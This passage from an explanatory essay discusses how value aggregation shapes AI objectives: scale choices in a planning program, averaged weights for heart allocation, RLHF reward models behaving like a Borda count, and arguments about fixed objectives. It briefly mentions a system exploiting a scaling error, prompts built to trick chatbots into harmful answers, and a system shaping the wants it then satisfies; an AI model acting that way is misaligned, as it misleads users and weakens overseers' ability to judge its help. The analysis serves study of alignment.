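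| | Unmet demand | Environmental burden | Loss, original scales | Loss, each scale stretched to its range | Loss, after someone proposes a very dirty plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan P | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.550 | 0.092 |
| Plan Q | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

On the original scales, Plan P wins despite having the worse environmental result. That may be right if the difference between 0.40 and 0.45 is trivial, but nobody has decided that it is. Stretching each scale so that the best plan gets 0 and the worst gets 1 makes Plan Q win easily. But this isn't neutral either, because adding a third plan with an environmental burden of 1.00 would widen the environmental scale and make Plan P win again, even if nobody would choose the third plan.

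Drawing the weights at random doesn't solve the problem. Shrinking a scale by a factor of 20 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 20, and 25 random draws are unlikely to include weights that correct for this. Fernández Salguero would instead work out exactly which weights make each system win, much as the town did with its range of weights. He would also treat rights as limits that no gain can offset. The program gave rights extra weight, but its code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so the extra weight could never count against the planner.

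The planner in this program follows its own rules and doesn't directly minimise the total loss, so the example shows a scaling error but not a system exploiting it. A system that did minimise the total would lower it a lot by cutting the losses with wide numerical ranges and hardly at all by cutting those with narrow ranges.

### Averaging people's values to allocate hearts

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, covered the whole process from asking people about their values to optimising a policy. They asked what the system as a whole should achieve, then used a computer to work out who should get each heart. Earlier studies of organ allocation had often asked people which of two patients should come first.

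Respondents compared two sets of results for the whole country at a time. In one pair, the first option gained 9.7 years of life per donor and the second gained 10.4. The second also had fewer deaths on the waiting list but gave fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. Respondents could choose either option or answer that it was too close to call.

The researchers put six objectives on scales from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and assumed that each person's score for an option was a weighted sum. If a person prefers option x to option y, their weights must give x the higher score, so each answer rules out some weights. The program chose each new pair of options to narrow down the remaining possible weights, and stopped when little uncertainty remained. This took about 40 comparisons per person. On average, the weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of a person's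 answers to ten new questions, which suggests that a weighted sum is a reasonable but imperfect description of what people want.

The researchers averaged the weights of 26 people and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score. They tested it in a simulation based on American transplant records from April to December 2019.

| Objective | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current US policy | Optimised policy |
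| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Patients transplanted within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients with a biological disadvantage | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
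| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The optimised policy did better than the current policy on everything except distance. It reached 95 per cent of the score that a computer could achieve if it knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive, while the current policy reached 66 per cent. But a simple rule that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement came from pursuing the most popular objective. The other weights mattered mainly for patients from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate was 60.8 per cent under the simple rule and 66.2 per cent under the optimised policy.

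These percentages measure how well each policy maximises the average weights, not whether the average is the right one. The 26 respondents came from academic communities and aren't necessarily representative of surgeons or patients, although Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is about the number of large transplant centres in the United States. The respondents also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation of the weight given to patients with a biological disadvantage, such as blood type O, was larger than the average weight, so a few people probably cared a great deal and many hardly at all.

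Averaging also requires assuming that everyone's weights can be put on a common scale, because a person's choices show the ratios between their weights but not the weights' overall size. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to one before averaging them. They describe maximising the result as utilitarian and acknowledge that it depends on this assumption.

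Suppose one person cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and fair access.

| Rule for scaling each person's weights | First person | Second person | Average | Points of access worth one point of life years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares add up to one | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.35 | 2.4 |
| Weights add up to one | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3.0 |

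A policy that gives up 2.7 points of access for each point of life years gained fails under the first rule and passes under the second, although neither person has changed their mind. Equal length favours people with broad concerns, because the weights of someone who cares equally about all six objectives add up to about 2.4, while the weights of someone who cares about only one add up to 1.

The scales of the objectives also affect the average. If the researchers had made the access scale cover twice as wide a range, the second person's weight on access would have doubled before the weights were scaled to equal length. One point of life years would then be worth about 3.2 of the original points of access, and the policy would also pass under the first rule. This would change people's relative influence without changing anyone's own trade-offs.

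Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake for each person. A patient who will die without a heart and a professor who is merely interested in the question would have equally long sets of weights. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify comparing people this way.

### What a language model learns from pooled comparisons

Developers of chatbots often use similar comparisons, but without working out each person's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. It is usually fitted so that

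Probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Developers train the chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model normally has no information about who made each comparison of answers in its training data, so it has to combine conflicting values into one score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, the share of comparisons they win against the alternatives. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of answers, and a reward model that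 can give any answer any score.

Suppose 60 per cent of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average against the other options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. This result is defensible because nobody ranks B last, while 40 per cent rank A last. But if C is removed, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, so the winner depends on whether the options include an answer that nobody ranks first. That is harder to defend, since C could even be a clumsier version of B that everyone recognises as worse.

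Optimising the scores makes this worse. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B when only 40 per cent do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the trained chatbot under ideal conditions:

New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how strongly the developers optimise for the score, and is unrelated to the β in the index formula. If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 10, the chatbot will produce B about 21 times as often as A.

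Pooling also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of well-being from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain 10, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. The scores would match that ranking if disagreement were only random noise that affected every answer in the same way.

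They also tested real data, in which evaluators had judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer 4 per cent of the time, and one trained on both sets of judgments did so 25 per cent of the time. Estimating a range of scores for each answer and ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the 25 per cent to 13 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This is a good result for safety, but the method also counts against any answer that people disagree about.

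### Later work on the Borda result

Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind the Borda result back to the logician Ernst Zermelo. They also show that routine decisions about data can change the voting method. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Answer A wins both of its contests, so it would come first. Keeping only the majority's choice therefore changes whose preferences prevail, even if an engineer thinks of it as removing noise from the data.

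The winner also depends on which pairs the evaluators compare. If no evaluator had compared A with C, A would also come first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the same dependence when majority preferences form a cycle.

Real reward models also can't score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model can then rank an answer below one that every evaluator likes less. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the comparisons can prevent this and make the scores respect majority preferences. It also cites a finding by Xiao and others that ordinary training follows the majority when a single evaluator labels each pair.

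Developers can also choose the voting method deliberately. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with people's own rankings. Each rule has faults, as Arrow's theorem implies, but developers would at least have to say which one they had chosen.

Asking each evaluator for more than one comparison could also help. With only one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one in which half the people love the first answer and half love the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about people's preferences. Developers could then give priority to people who would otherwise do badly.

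### Ways to avoid a single pooled score

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on how language models can represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Its example is whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

A chatbot could describe the main positions that people hold. This avoids ranking the positions, although someone still has to decide which ones to include. The chatbot could also answer from a perspective the user chooses, such as one that puts people with limited mobility first. Developers then need no common objective, as long as each choice mainly affects the person who makes it. But the chatbot may follow a stereotype of the chosen group, so Wu and Bodhwani want developers to check its answers against what members of that group think.

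Another approach is to match the spread of views. If 50 per cent of people want more car-free streets, 30 per cent want them with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the chatbot should give those answers in the same proportions. Training still minimises a single number, the difference between the chatbot's mix of answers and people's, but this doesn't require ranking one view above another.

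A chatbot can match the overall spread of opinion and still misrepresent each group. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group favour a proposal. A chatbot that attributed each group's views to the other would still match the overall figure of 50 per cent. Developers can catch such errors by checking each group separately, but they then have to decide what counts as a group. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence, as it did when the town's doctors and nurses registered separately.

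Halpern and colleagues describe a method that compares chatbots' answers without scoring each one. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix in pairwise comparisons. In the example above, it would always choose A. If majority preferences went in a circle, as they did with the town's clinic, centre and bus, it would give each option a third of the time. Splitting the choice this way is reasonable for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, but less so for a council that can build only one project.

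Protecting the worst-served group requires a single objective, which is to maximise the score of the lowest-scoring group. It also requires scores that mean the same thing for each group.

Before any training, members of the public might deliberate and agree on a set of principles, sometimes called a collective constitution, for developers to train the system on. This gives the objective a better claim to public support, but the system still has to apply the principles when they conflict. Wu and Bodhwani add that neither broad agreement nor better results for the worst-served group guarantees that a system preserves the full range of views.

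The methods that avoid a single objective work best for conversation, where a chatbot can describe three views about who should get a donor heart. They are less useful to a hospital that has to choose one patient to receive it.

### Could any fixed objective be good enough?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed objective can keep an increasingly capable and independent system aligned with human values. The argument has three premises:

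1. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to value.
2. Basic values conflict and have no common measure, as Berlin held, so no function that scores every outcome can represent them completely.
3. A widely used system changes the world for which people wrote its objective. For example, it might obtain users' consent only because it has built up their trust, and a rule that requires explicit approval wouldn't detect this.

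One response to the second premise is to keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up. Spizzirri replies that, to act, a system must still weight the objectives implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Fleurbaey makes a similar argument about dashboards.

The best reply is that people are in the same position. A human moderator deciding whether to remove an offensive post must choose between free expression and safety without a complete theory of how they compare, and we don't conclude that nobody should moderate. An incomplete objective can still lead to acceptable decisions within a limited task, especially if it includes floors and people can review the results. Spizzirri largely accepts this for bounded tools that people monitor, and says a fixed objective is often adequate for them. The heart policy could be such a tool if doctors could overrule it and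 officials regularly checked its results.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about systems that act widely and with little supervision. Regular updates would help. Spizzirri agrees in part, but objects that each update provides only "a fresher dead snapshot" of people's values. But laws and budgets are also fixed between revisions. The important difference is how much damage an error can do before the next revision, and a fast system that makes many decisions can do more.

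Updates are also less useful if the system has influenced the people it learns from. Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Users' approval would then be weak evidence that the system was helping them, so reviewers would need other evidence, such as changes in users' health or friendships.

Spizzirri proposes a system whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, so that even its concepts can change. This might address the third premise better than periodic updates do. But the system would still have to choose one action at a time, so the objection to keeping several objectives separate also applies to it.
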